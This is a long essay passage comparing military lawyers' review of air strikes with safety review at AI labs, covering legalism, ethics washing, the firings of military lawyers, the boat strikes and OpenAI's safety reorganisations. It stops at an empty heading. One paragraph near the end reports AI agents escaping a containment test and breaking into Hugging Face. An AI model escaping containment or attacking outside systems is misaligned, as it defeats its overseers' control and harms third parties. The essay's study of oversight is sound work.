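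The later consequences also depended on someone outside the chain of command, such as a juror, a judge or a defence lawyer, knowing what the government had claimed. The reply is therefore stronger for legal positions that a state announces publicly than for advice that a lawyer gives in private, because outsiders cannot hold an army to advice they have never seen.

### Asking only what is lawful

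Law may also change how officers think when no lawyer is present. In *The Rise of US Military Legalism* (2026), Doyle Hodges, a Navy veteran of 25 years and dean of academics at the Naval War College, uses "military legalism" to mean that officers justify the use of force by legal reasoning instead of traditional professional judgment. They ask whether a strike fits a category that the rules allow rather than whether it is necessary, humane and honourable.

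*Legal-ism Mission Creep* (Forst, 2026), a review of the book, describes two signs of legalism. One is parsing a rule's text to reach a result that defeats the rule's purpose. The other is advocacy, when officers argue for a position as a lawyer argues for a client instead of giving balanced advice. In Iraq in 2003 and 2004, for example, officers read the self-defence exception so creatively that they could skip the full targeting analysis. A special operations unit did much the same before a deadly strike at Baghuz, Syria, in 2019.

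Hodges's other main case is the Marine deployment to Beirut in the early 1980s. The Marines had no lawyers with them, but their commanders justified holding back by closely parsing the rules on self-defence. Hodges takes this as a hint that officers had absorbed legal habits, though he admits that ordinary military honour could also explain it.

If Hodges is right about Beirut, legalism reduced the use of force there. People who defend embedded review would call this anticipatory compliance and count it as a success. Hodges thinks legalism is neither good nor bad in itself, but does harm when legal reasoning replaces professional ethics instead of adding to it.

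Hodges's evidence that legalism has spread is thin. He counts military lawyers, compares their numbers with those of other troops, and looks at publications and officers' education. Much of the quantitative evidence comes from a single 2007 workload survey, which covered only Navy lawyers and has no Army or Air Force equivalent. Even complete data on lawyers' work wouldn't show how commanders reason. Hodges concedes that much of his evidence isn't definitive.

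The comparison with the past is also doubtful. My Lai happened when officers supposedly relied on honour and professional judgment, and the Army brought in more law partly because of the massacre.

### Procedures adopted for show

People can build a review process that is mostly for show without planning to deceive anyone. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often set up a department or procedure because outsiders expect them to have one. Having it brings trust and money, whether or not it helps with the work. But following the procedure strictly might slow the work down, so people let their work differ from the official procedure, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers then avoid inspecting too closely and assume that everyone is acting in good faith.

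An AI lab's safety committee could come to mainly legitimise decisions through a series of reasonable steps. Investors expect a safety committee, so the lab creates one. It meets once a month, while the developers change their models every week. To avoid delays, the developers start sending the committee summaries of what they have already done, and everyone involved could still sincerely believe that the lab reviews its models.

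Lauren Edelman's research on American employers showed how the law can come to accept such procedures. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but gave employers little guidance on how to comply. Employers responded with equal-opportunity offices, written policies and internal complaint procedures. Edelman called these symbolic structures, because they signal compliance whether or not they reduce discrimination.

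Personnel managers claimed that a complaint procedure would protect a company in court before much case law supported them, and judges gradually came to agree. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave employers a defence in some harassment cases if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the help on offer. In a 2011 study of federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999, Edelman and several colleagues found that judges had become more likely over that period to accept the existence of structures such as complaint procedures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked.

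Reisner's remark about forbidden acts describes much the same process. In both cases, the people the law is meant to restrain act on a reading that suits them, and if enough of them do so for long enough, it becomes the accepted reading. Something similar could happen if courts had to decide whether an AI lab had taken reasonable care. A judge could check that the lab had a safety framework and a committee much more easily than assess whether either was any good.

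A symbolic structure can still do some good. For example, a company may hire a complaints officer purely for appearances, but the person it hires may take the job seriously.

### Ethics washing

Critics of technology companies use the term "ethics washing" for review that mainly improves appearances. Green (2021), in *Technology Ethics in Action*, defines it as using the language of ethics to defuse criticism and resist regulation without committing to ethical behaviour. Companies including Microsoft, Google and Facebook set up ethics teams or advisory boards in the 2010s, and many organisations published principles. In one sample of 36 prominent sets of AI principles, two dated from 2014 and 16 from 2018. Green calls the results vague and toothless. A principle such as "AI should be socially beneficial" rules out hardly any product a company would want to sell.

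In 2020 the legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned against "ethics bashing", by which she meant dismissing ethics altogether because companies misuse the word. Whether a lab should build something is still a real question, even if its ethics board exists only for show.

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) looked for ethics washing in what OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025. Of 424 articles on the company's website, only 16 (3.8%) used "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced a new compliance chief whose previous job title, at Uber, had included the word. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven mentioned ethics in the text. "Safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into a narrower vocabulary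 of safety and risk, which they call significant ethics washing.

The counts show that OpenAI's website rarely discusses ethics by name. The charge of ethics washing is harder to support, because on Green's definition a company washes by talking about ethics, and OpenAI hardly did. More importantly, the study covers public texts, not decisions. A lab could cancel a dangerous model or release it on schedule, however often it publishes the word "ethics". Wilfley and colleagues call for research on how such statements correspond to technical practice.

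Their literature review mentions a 2020 study by Will Orr and Jenny Davis, in which AI practitioners felt that more powerful institutions had displaced responsibility from them. This is closer to Jones's work, in which commanders said that their strikes were the lawyer's responsibility, but the 2020 study doesn't show that a safety reviewer caused the feeling.

### Evidence that would tell them apart

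Both sides can explain a lawyer who approves most strikes and a commander who is glad of the advice. Their predictions differ more clearly for strikes that outsiders are unlikely to discover. If review mainly supplies a public defence, we would expect reviewers to take more care over strikes that journalists will hear about than over secret ones that endanger just as many civilians, whereas if it mainly constrains commanders, the care should be about the same. To test this, a researcher would need access to classified files and would have to compare strikes with similar expected harm.

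Comparing drafts of a strike plan from before and after the lawyer's review would help show whether the lawyer made the strike safer or only made it possible. The date of the legal opinion matters too, because an opinion written after the commander has decided can't have influenced the decision.

An experiment could test whether a lawyer's clearance reassures officers. Researchers could give them all the same written description of a doubtful strike and tell half of them that a lawyer had no objection. If that half approved the strike more often, and asked fewer questions about whether it was worth the civilian deaths, the clearance would have affected more than their view of the law.

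Comparing internal deployment with public release at AI labs is similar to comparing secret and public strikes. Outsiders see much less of internal deployment, though the model may already be able to do serious damage at that stage. If a lab tests a model thoroughly before its own staff can use it, and is willing to delay that use, its reviewers are probably doing more than preparing a defence. A lab that leaves most testing until just before the public launch would look more like the organisations Meyer and Rowan described, unless it could show that internal use carried much less risk.

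## The case that legal reviewers obstruct, and the dispute over lawfare

Some soldiers and politicians, unlike Dickinson and Jones, complain that lawyers hold armies back too much. These critics agree with Dickinson that lawyers change what commanders do, and they think the changes get soldiers killed and let enemies escape.

A lawyer obstructs when their advice blocks or delays a lawful action that was worth taking. Suppose a drone finds a rocket crew setting up in a field near a farmhouse. The lawyer asks for another look at the farmhouse, which takes ten minutes, and by then the crew has fired and left. If the rockets kill a family in the next town, nobody will record the legal review as a cause of those deaths. Obstruction is about as hard to observe as restraint, because in both cases nobody records what would have happened without the lawyer's advice.

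### How "lawfare" changed its target

Charles Dunlap, then a colonel and lawyer in the US Air Force, popularised the military meaning of "lawfare" in a 2001 paper for a Harvard conference, though a few writers had used the word earlier. He meant a way of fighting that uses law to achieve a military aim. Dunlap was worried about enemies who couldn't defeat American forces directly and instead used real or staged violations of the law to turn the public against a war. For example, a force that stores rockets beside a market benefits whether the attacker leaves the rockets alone or strikes them and risks killing civilians on camera.

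Dunlap later defined lawfare more neutrally, as the use or misuse of law in place of conventional military means. In one of his examples, the US government kept a company's satellite pictures of Afghanistan from the enemy in 2001 by buying exclusive rights to them, so it didn't have to attack a satellite. On this definition an army can practise lawfare too, and it needs lawyers to do it well.

Others applied the word "lawfare" to people who took governments to court. The Pentagon's National Defense Strategy of 2005 warned of a "strategy of the weak" that used judicial processes alongside terrorism, and supporters of the Bush administration's detention policy accused lawyers for Guantánamo prisoners of lawfare. Using the word this way treats a case as an abuse before a court has heard it. Guantánamo prisoners won at the Supreme Court in 2004, 2006 and 2008. More recently, Donald Trump's supporters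 have called the criminal cases against him lawfare.

The accusation of lawfare can also extend to an army's own lawyers. An enemy's legal complaints slow an attack only if someone on the attacking side acts on them, and that person is often the lawyer in the targeting cell. A lawyer who demands more caution than the law requires could therefore unintentionally help the enemy. But if the lawyer is right about the law, ignoring the advice would give the enemy a real violation to publicise.

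### Two complaints about military lawyers

Complaints of obstruction have come in cycles. Jack Goldsmith, one of the two professors whom Scharf set out to answer, describes them in Executive Functions' *The Decaying Legal Culture in the Defense Department*. Some critics said lawyers had hampered NATO in Kosovo. Others later blamed them for rules of engagement that were far stricter than the laws of war and put American troops at greater risk. But commanders had adopted those rules themselves, to win over civilians. The lawyers helped write the rules and explained them to the troops, who could easily conclude that the lawyers had imposed them.

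Pete Hegseth, who became defense secretary in January 2025, had served as an infantry officer in Iraq. According to Goldsmith, he resented cautious legal advice, the release of suspected insurgents for lack of evidence, and war crimes investigations of his unit. He attacked military lawyers in his 2024 book, *The War on Warriors*. In September 2025, when the administration renamed his department the Department of War, he promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality", as the ABA Journal reports.

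Hegseth has made two different complaints about military lawyers. The first is that they block orders. He said the top lawyers he fired were potential "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief" (Defense One, *Hegseth orders ‘ruthless’ review of JAGs*, 2026). The second is that legal offices have "grown bloated, duplicative" and pull judge advocates away from "advising commanders in the fight", which he said in a statement covered by Stars and Stripes (2026).

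Someone who thinks lawyers block good orders would want them further from decisions or more compliant, while someone who thinks they spend too long on contracts and property would move them closer to commanders. Closeness to commanders is also Dickinson's first condition for an effective compliance unit.

Some people who distrust Hegseth support the complaint about duplication. Frank Rosenblatt, a retired Army lawyer who heads the National Institute of Military Justice, agreed that some legal functions had probably become bloated, but wanted public hearings on how to fix them. Aaron Brynildson, a former judge advocate who now teaches law, told Defense One that the services should keep their judge advocates and place them closer to commanders.

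Garrett Ham defends Hegseth's diagnosis at greater length in *The JAG Corps Is Broken*, drawing on his six years as a judge advocate. He argues that the President is bound by the law but not by his lawyers' opinions, so a commander who rejects legal advice hasn't wronged anyone. In his view, military lawyers too often replace the commander's judgment with their own, including their political judgment. Many now join straight from law school and have never led troops. Ham would normally reserve senior legal posts for people who first served as combat officers, and he praises the Marines, whose lawyers complete the same infantry-focused training as other officers. He discounts protests from retired senior lawyers because they ran the system he is criticising.

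Ham's evidence comes mostly from courts-martial. He saw political pressure lead prosecutors to bring sexual assault cases that he thought lacked probable cause. He withdrew from such cases, and the prosecutions went ahead without him. In another case, the military's highest court ruled 3–2 that the Navy's top lawyer had illegally meddled in the conviction of a Navy SEAL. Ham may be right about all of this, but he is describing lawyers who gave in to pressure or applied it. Firing lawyers for being roadblocks seems more likely to add to that pressure than to relieve it.

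None of these complaints includes a count of lawful strikes that lawyers stopped. A researcher could look for such strikes by having independent lawyers re-examine those that were refused or delayed, then checking what the intended targets did next. Those who argue that lawyers obstruct must also account for Jones's interviews, in which lawyers described telling hesitant commanders that the law allowed more than they thought.

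General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed a milder limit on advisers in June 2026, when he told graduates that officers should advise on whether the military can do something and leave whether it should to civilians. Just Security's *Can We Do This?* (2026) argues that legality is part of "can", and that officers may also properly advise on some of "should". Under Caine's distinction, a military lawyer who says that a strike is lawful but unwise may look obstructive, while one who says only that it is lawful may give the commander the false comfort that worried Jones.

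### Firings, transfers and a review

On 21 February 2025 Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, Lieutenant Generals Joseph Berger and Charles Plummer. News reports often count the Navy's top lawyer as a third, but Ham notes that the Navy lawyer had already asked to retire and that another admiral was filling in. Hegseth cited no misconduct. Ham cites CNN reporting that Berger had raised legal concerns about using Texas National Guard soldiers to enforce immigration law and about mass firings of recently hired federal employees. A week before Berger was fired, the department's acting general counsel allegedly told him to stop meddling.

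Two days after the firings, Hegseth announced that the top legal posts would drop from three-star to two-star rank. Congress had raised them to three stars in a 2008 defence law, after American soldiers abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. As two-star officers, the lawyers had been missing the meetings where officials settled interrogation policy. Ham thinks the cut was a mistake, because a defence secretary who wants good legal advice should want the lawyers at such meetings.

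The new top lawyers for the Army and Air Force came from the reserves instead of the active-duty legal corps, and the Navy's came from the Marines. Dunlap, by then a retired major general, warned that many would see any replacement as "simply a compliant politico". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification* reported that the Air Force went at least nine months without a permanent top lawyer. Its acting top lawyer had stepped down after eight months, Defense One's *Hegseth fired the Air Force’s top lawyer* (2025) reported. The Senate confirmed the replacements without hearings. Congress's measure on future firings, described in Defense One's *Pentagon would have to explain future JAG firings under NDAA provision* (2025), only requires the secretary to notify Congress and give a reason. Separate promotion chains are supposed to protect reviewers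 from this kind of pressure. AI labs raise a similar worry when they reorganise their safety teams.

By late summer 2025 the Pentagon had also approved sending about 600 of its lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges. Far fewer seem to have gone, as *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs* (Novelly, 2026) reports that dozens of military lawyers were moved to temporary jobs as immigration judges and special attorneys. Republican lawmakers dropped a provision limiting the practice. A Senate committee's bill would instead have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, study how the practice affects morale and readiness, according to *Pentagon’s use of JAGs in civilian roles would be probed* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

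These transfers are hard to reconcile with Hegseth's complaint that civilian work draws lawyers away from commanders. But the Air Force and Navy still gained judge advocates overall. In late 2025 the Air Force had 1,236, nine more than a year earlier, and the Navy had about 1,030, up from roughly 1,000. Civilian staff numbers fell, in the Navy's case from about 700 to about 550.

On 11 March 2026 Hegseth ordered a "ruthless, no-excuses review" of the legal offices. He said they should be judged only by whether they make the military more lethal, according to Federal News Network's *DoD launches review of legal offices*. By that standard, a lawyer who correctly advises against an unlawful strike could look like a failure.

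The written order was milder than the video announcing it. The Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026) gave the services 45 days to report and six months to make changes. It recommended that uniformed lawyers keep military operations and the law of armed conflict, while civilian general counsels, who are political appointees, handle subjects such as property and procurement. It also directed the services to preserve their top lawyers' independence and allowed the services to recommend those lawyers for three-star rank again. An insider had told Defense One that the reorganisation would probably move legal decisions to the political appointees, but on paper the memo doesn't move legal decisions about targeting.

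At least one service sent in its plan in April, according to Defense One's *Hegseth memo calls for sweeping, open-ended review of Pentagon's legal system* (2026), but in May the department declined to describe the findings. On 8 May Hegseth ordered another review by a standing panel, with interim reports and no end date. The year before, he had gutted a panel that Congress created to oversee military law. Hegseth said the new review was "not about tearing anything down", in a statement that the advocacy group STARRS (2026) reproduced.

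### Legal advice on the boat strikes

On 2 September 2025 American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean and killed 11 people whom the administration accused of smuggling drugs for a Venezuelan gang. The campaign later spread to the Pacific. The death toll had reached 234 by 30 September 2026, according to *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026), a statement from the ACLU, a civil liberties group that is suing the government. Ceder's *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (2026) reported that a strike on 30 November killed six more.

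The main legal question is whether an armed conflict exists, which Reisner also faced in Israel. If the United States isn't in an armed conflict with the cartels, killing suspected smugglers who pose no immediate threat is murder. Maurer (2025), in *Are Military Lawyers Being Sidelined?*, argues that no such conflict existed and says most experts thought the first strike unlawful. A lawyer in a targeting cell could carefully check distinction, proportionality and precautions and still clear an unlawful killing, because someone else had wrongly decided that an armed conflict existed.

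President Trump answered that question himself by determining that an armed conflict existed. Goldsmith finds the determination unpersuasive but says it binds everyone inside the government, including military lawyers. An executive order of February 2025 also bars government employees from advancing a legal position that contradicts the President or the attorney general, unless they have permission. Goldsmith connects this with AI companies because the Pentagon has pressed leading labs to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes". That condition offers little protection if the government can decide for itself what is lawful.

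Some lawyers did object. The Independent relays an NBC report that Colonel Paul Meagher, the top lawyer at Southern Command, which oversees forces in the Caribbean, questioned the legality of the strikes. He reportedly did so in August 2025, before the first strike, and more senior officials overruled him. The Daily Beast cites a Wall Street Journal report that other military lawyers and officials gave written and verbal warnings. The Pentagon denied that its lawyers had raised such concerns. Meagher's commander, Admiral Alvin Holsey, retired early, reportedly in part because he disagreed with the strikes.

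The written legal opinion came late. According to *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026), the federal judge's ruling in the lawsuit, Trump authorised force on 25 July 2025 and Hegseth ordered the boat strikes on 5 August. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, issued the opinion on 5 September, three days after the first strike. But officials may have had advice earlier from the lawyers who wrote it. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ memo says US troops safe from prosecution over smuggling boat strikes* relays a report that the administration sought the opinion in July.

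Three officials told The Intercept (2025) that the opinion was meant to shield service members from prosecution. It reportedly includes a long section on defences to criminal charges. Goldsmith, who once ran the office that wrote it, thinks lawyers include such a section only when the client is unusually worried about breaking the law. Two sources said the opinion treats the drugs as lawful targets because they earn money for the cartels. This reasoning resembles an argument Jones criticises, that an attacker may bomb whatever sustains an enemy's war effort.

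At least one embedded lawyer advised during the operation. The first strike on 2 September left survivors, and a second killed them. The laws of war forbid attacks on shipwrecked people who are no longer fighting. Turse (2025) reports in *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* that Admiral Frank Bradley asked his command's top lawyer, Colonel Cara Hamaguchi, for advice before ordering the second strike. A military spokesperson quoted by Common Dreams would confirm only that Bradley "sought advice from his lawyer and then made a decision". That statement does not show whether the lawyer approved, objected or suggested a rescue.

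Three weeks after the first strike, Maurer listed several possibilities: commanders might not have asked their lawyers, or might have ignored them; the lawyers might have slipped into groupthink; or superiors might have told them to accept a conclusion from above. The later reports point mainly to lawyers being told what to conclude, and also to senior officials overruling objections. Steve Lepper, a retired Air Force lawyer, told Defense One that serving judge advocates say they receive these opinions to implement, without being asked for input.

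### What the removals show

Hegseth would have had little reason to fire lawyers he thought were harmless, which supports the view that reviewers constrain. Scharf made a similar argument about officials who hid their plans from the State Department's lawyers. But the firings are only evidence of what Hegseth believed, and he could be mistaken about how much the lawyers had mattered.

The firings suggest that senior lawyers could get in the administration's way in Washington, but they are weaker evidence about whether lawyers were restraining air strikes. The fired officers were their services' top lawyers, who advise the civilian secretary and the chief of staff, while commands such as Southern Command have their own lawyers to review strikes. Berger's reported objections were about domestic matters. The firings could still affect targeting if junior lawyers responded by keeping quiet.

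Critics who say legal review legitimises violence can reply that Hegseth discarded only the appearance of restraint. Military lawyers had approved killings on disputed legal theories long before 2025, and a government that openly mocks "tepid legality" may no longer need that appearance. On this view, the lawyers' departure changes the appearance of violence more than the amount.

The administration still wanted legal approval, which complicates this reply. Hegseth defended the boat strikes by saying "We got lawyers on lawyers". Charles Young, the nominee for Army general counsel, told senators that lawyers from across the national security establishment had contributed to the Justice Department's opinion, according to KVIA. The administration seems to have valued approval while removing or overruling people who might withhold it.

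But this approval may have mattered mostly to people inside the government. Engelmayer held that the Pentagon had treated the secret memo as its "working law", and in October 2026 he refused to withdraw an order requiring the government to tell him who had seen it. While the memo stays secret, opponents can't use it the way they used the public claims in Savarese and Witt's examples, but it can still reassure the people who carry out strikes.

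A similar dispute over the Bush administration's interrogation policy went differently. Military lawyers objected to a broad Justice Department opinion, and the administration heard them out and didn't fire them. Senators from the President's own party then helped pass a 2005 law that restricted harsh interrogation. The lawyers in 2025 had much less help from Congress, so their failure to stop the boat strikes doesn't show that such lawyers never constrain anyone.

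A group of former judge advocates says that many of the administration's actions would not have happened with proper legal safeguards. The claim is plausible for the boat strikes, since a senior lawyer reportedly objected before they began. It is much harder to establish for a particular strike in the war with Iran. In March 2026, Defense One reported that an airstrike on an Iranian elementary school had killed 175 people and that early evidence reportedly suggested the United States was responsible. The report contains no evidence that the firings or transfers caused those deaths. If analysts had wrongly identified the school as a military building, for example, an independent lawyer might still have cleared the strike.

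## Independence: who hires, promotes and removes the reviewer

A reviewer who could lose their job for objecting has a reason to keep quiet. The independent hierarchy of military lawyers that Dickinson describes is meant to weaken that reason, but Hegseth's firing of its top lawyers showed that a government can override it. Most AI labs never had such a hierarchy.

### What protects a judge advocate

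American judge advocates are licensed lawyers. A state bar can discipline them for knowingly giving false advice, and if they leave the service over a bad order, they can practise law elsewhere. AI safety staff are not licensed, and no professional body can punish them for clearing a dangerous model or defend them when they refuse to clear one.

Judge advocates also belong to a corps whose own senior officers recommend where they serve. Under Article 6 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a commander's chief lawyer may write directly to the lawyer of a higher command, so a lawyer whose general dismisses a warning can raise it with someone else. Since 2004 a federal statute has forbidden Defense Department officials to interfere with the independent legal advice that judge advocates give commanders. By contrast, a lab's safety reviewer works under an employment contract. In California,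 where several leading labs are based, an employer can usually end such a contract without giving a reason, unless whistleblower law or another exception applies.

External law also makes it easier to object. A judge advocate can tell a colonel that a strike would be a crime under rules the colonel can't change, whereas the executives who want a release usually control the policy that a safety reviewer cites.

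Many lab staff also own shares in their employer, whereas a judge advocate earns the same salary whether or not a military strike goes ahead. Suppose a safety researcher with $2 million of stock is deciding whether to recommend delaying a model due to launch next month. If the delay would lower the share price by 5%, it would cost the researcher $100,000. The shares also give the researcher a reason to fear a disaster that could ruin the company, but that disaster is further off than the launch and may never happen.

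In some respects lab staff are freer than military lawyers. An officer usually can't resign in the middle of a posting, and one who reveals a classified strike plan risks prison. A safety researcher can leave within weeks, often for a rival lab, and can criticise the industry in public while still employed. In July 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition asking for ways to slow AI development. Serving military lawyers seem very unlikely to petition against an air campaign in such numbers.

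### Close enough to hear, free enough to object

A lawyer with a separate career path can still be excluded from planning. Jones recounts in his Lieber Institute article that one of the Air Force's leading planners in the Gulf War of 1990–91 got rid of the lawyer in the targeting cell over a "clash of personalities". The planner could do this without changing the lawyer's rank or pay. The phrase could describe a dispute with a lawyer who was wrong, tactless, or right about something the planner didn't want to hear.

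Commanders still have wide discretion over how much they involve their lawyers. Some keep a lawyer beside them day and night, while others prefer to page one when needed. Many advisers told Jones that fitting in with commanders and staff was important. They introduced themselves around the targeting cell, requested extra intelligence and asked to sit in on meetings they might otherwise have missed.

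Fitting in may only mean being polite, but it may also mean learning which objections annoy people and raising fewer of them. After a year of fitting in, a lawyer might not notice the difference between the two.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that planners propose 100 strikes that a good review ought to stop. A lawyer who sits with the planners hears about 90 of them in time but, having become friendly with the planners, objects to only 40% of those, or 36 strikes. A lawyer in a distant office would object to 90% of the bad strikes but hears about only 40 of them, and so also objects to 36. Moving the lawyer closer to the planners doesn't increase the number of objections if the lawyer's willingness to object falls as fast as the flow of information rises.

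Armies try to keep the lawyer both informed and independent by seating the lawyer with the planners and leaving promotion largely to the legal corps. If that worked perfectly, the lawyer would learn of 90 bad strikes and object to 81 of them. Jones's interviews suggest why the real figure would be lower. Friendship affects people's judgment even when it doesn't affect their promotion, and the planners can still stop inviting the lawyer.

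At a lab the same executives often control the reviewer's access, pay and job, so a reviewer who annoys them risks all three.

### The four conditions inside a company

Two interview studies describe how internal reviewers fare in technology companies. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 employees, academics and consultants, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at a company. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people between February and July 2023. The interviewees worked on AI ethics at eight American companies, five of which mainly served businesses and three of which were in social media.

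The interviewees worked on subjects such as fairness, misinformation and harmful content, in what the first section called ethics and product-safety teams. Their experience may not carry over to staff who test for catastrophic risks. Both samples may also be missing people who had signed strict agreements or feared being recognised.

The interviews suggest that Dickinson's first condition, integration with operational staff, is harder for an AI lab to meet than it looked, even though safety staff and developers can share an office. Product teams often came to the ethics staff only when they had already trained a model and were about to launch it. One interviewee in the later study had worked on a team with its own engineers and designers but no product, so its members had to go round the company looking for products to work on. Another said that product teams had brought in the ethics staff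 at a different stage each time and had varied in how much they showed them.

Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director, whom they call Siva, at a company that academics had repeatedly criticised for racial bias in its algorithms. Siva had never consulted the company's fairness team and said he hadn't needed to. No rule required him to consult it, whereas ministers at the British Foreign Office sent back papers that the lawyers hadn't seen.

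Like Jones's lawyers, the ethics staff got access by making friends. They worked out who had influence on a team, offered workshops, and tried not to message the engineers too often. Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had no authority to require ethics work and had to build support for it. This sometimes worked well, but ethics entrepreneurs naturally spend more time with teams that welcome them, and teams that avoid review may need it more.

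Frontier safety staff may be better integrated than this. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI researcher, helped investigate why the company's newest models had become harder to monitor by reading their written reasoning. An outsider without access to the models and their training could hardly have done that.

The second condition, commitment to the rules, seems the easiest for companies to meet. Many interviewees cared a great deal about the work, and several said that colleagues from marginalised groups were often the most invested and felt the most pressure. But commitment can drive people out. One man, whom the researchers call Dave, started his company's AI ethics work and later left, partly because he expected that he would find a serious problem just before a launch and have to become a whistleblower, with nothing to protect him. If people like Dave leave, a company may still have an ethics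 team but slowly lose its most stubborn members.

The interviews suggest that ethics staff lacked an independent hierarchy to support them. A former engineer told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of someone's launch. Companies also reorganised constantly, and each change could cut ethics staff off from allies they had spent months winning over. One intern had three bosses in three months. A judge advocate, by contrast, still belongs to the same legal corps after a commander leaves.

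Ethics staff also had little power to reward good conduct or punish breaches, which is Dickinson's fourth condition. Product managers controlled the time and money for a fairness test. Companies judged employees on measures such as revenue and monthly users, so an engineer who delayed a launch to fix an ethical problem could miss a target and gain nothing. Somebody told Dave that getting the chief executive to adopt a single company-wide ethics target would have "changed everything".

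Ahlawat and colleagues looked more closely at whether this work changed products. The staff often got companies to adopt documents, release procedures and reusable testing tools. But the researchers found a large gap between adopting these practices and changing a product's direction, the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described in 1977. Ahlawat and colleagues didn't measure how often recommendations succeeded, and they couldn't have estimated a reliable rate from 26 interviews. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. One such recommendation was enough for an auditor to be included in the 80%, so the share of recommendations that companies ignored could be much lower.

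Two arguments worked better than others: that regulators might demand a change, and that the change would improve the product. One woman in the earlier study very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make something better. The State Department lawyers kept their influence in much the same way, by bringing solutions. But some objections can't be put this way. Several people described features for which the right answer was to leave AI out, and "don't build it" is hard to present as quality control. *Minimum Viable Ethics* takes its title from the narrow kind of ethics that results, which covers little beyond compliance and product quality.

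Safety frameworks give frontier reviewers some of what these ethics staff wanted. Engineers kept asking the ethics staff what score was good enough, 80% or 85%, and there was often no answer. A capability threshold gives a partial answer, and if a framework requires tests before release, the reviewer doesn't have to beg for a meeting. So a frontier safety team could have more influence than the interviews suggest, even with no more independence.

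Research on frontier labs is thinner. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, using governance documents, public statements and reports of disputes. "Ethics suppression" means a company keeps its review structure but gives it less influence over decisions. Frimpong concludes that competition can cause this by shortening the time for review and weakening reviewers' ability to escalate concerns. The explanation is plausible, but all four companies face intense competition, so the comparison can't show that reviewers would do better without it. Public documents also reveal little about private arguments over a release.

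### OpenAI's safety teams, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff more publicly than any other lab. In 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. In October 2024 OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI, and the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, a small team that promoted the company's mission to staff and the public.

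None of these three teams decided whether a model was safe to release. Losing them may have weakened OpenAI's research and the advice its leaders heard, but the changes in the summer of 2026 are more relevant to review.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, whose work had included testing models for dangerous capabilities, left in July 2026. According to a Wired report relayed in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain took over Heidecke's role on an interim basis, becoming the third person to lead safety systems since 2024, after Lilian Weng and Heidecke. Stan counts the reorganisation as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under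 a research lead.

The merger can be defended with Dickinson's own conditions. Safety staff who share a boss with researchers should hear about a new training method earlier and find it easier to get a test added. But the merger also weakens the independent hierarchy. In any company someone eventually weighs safety against progress, and that person's seniority matters. If a safety lead and a research lead disagree and both report to Glaese, she can settle the disagreement, and the chief executive or the board may never hear about it. How much independence safety staff lose depends largely on whether they can still take a disagreement past her.

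In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Next Web repeated the newspaper's account in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) without first asking OpenAI for comment. It later added a denial it had received from an OpenAI spokesperson: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story by then.

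Neither side disputes that responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk now lies with senior staff within existing teams. OpenAI said that its leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom it called its head of safety. Nobody seems to have lost a job. The two sides disagree largely about whether people who do this work in separate parts of the company, under one head, are still a team.

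Constantin argues that no single team now has the whole picture. This would matter most for a danger that spans more than one subject. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used cyber skills, but they had also escaped a test meant to contain them. A cyber specialist might judge the skills tolerable, and a colleague elsewhere might judge the escape unlikely to recur, without either considering the combination. Jain could put the two judgments together, if the specialists report enough detail and she has time to read it. Splitting the work also has an advantage, since a biologist who sits with the people building biological safeguards will probably understand them better.

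The reorganisations show how easily OpenAI can change who its safety reviewers report to. Chen could announce the safety teams' new boss in a memo, whereas an American general who wanted to take over the legal corps would need Congress to change the law. The reorganisations don't establish that OpenAI's reviewers became less effective. Companies reorganise for many reasons, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI called this change streamlining before a stock market listing.

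### Three dismissals

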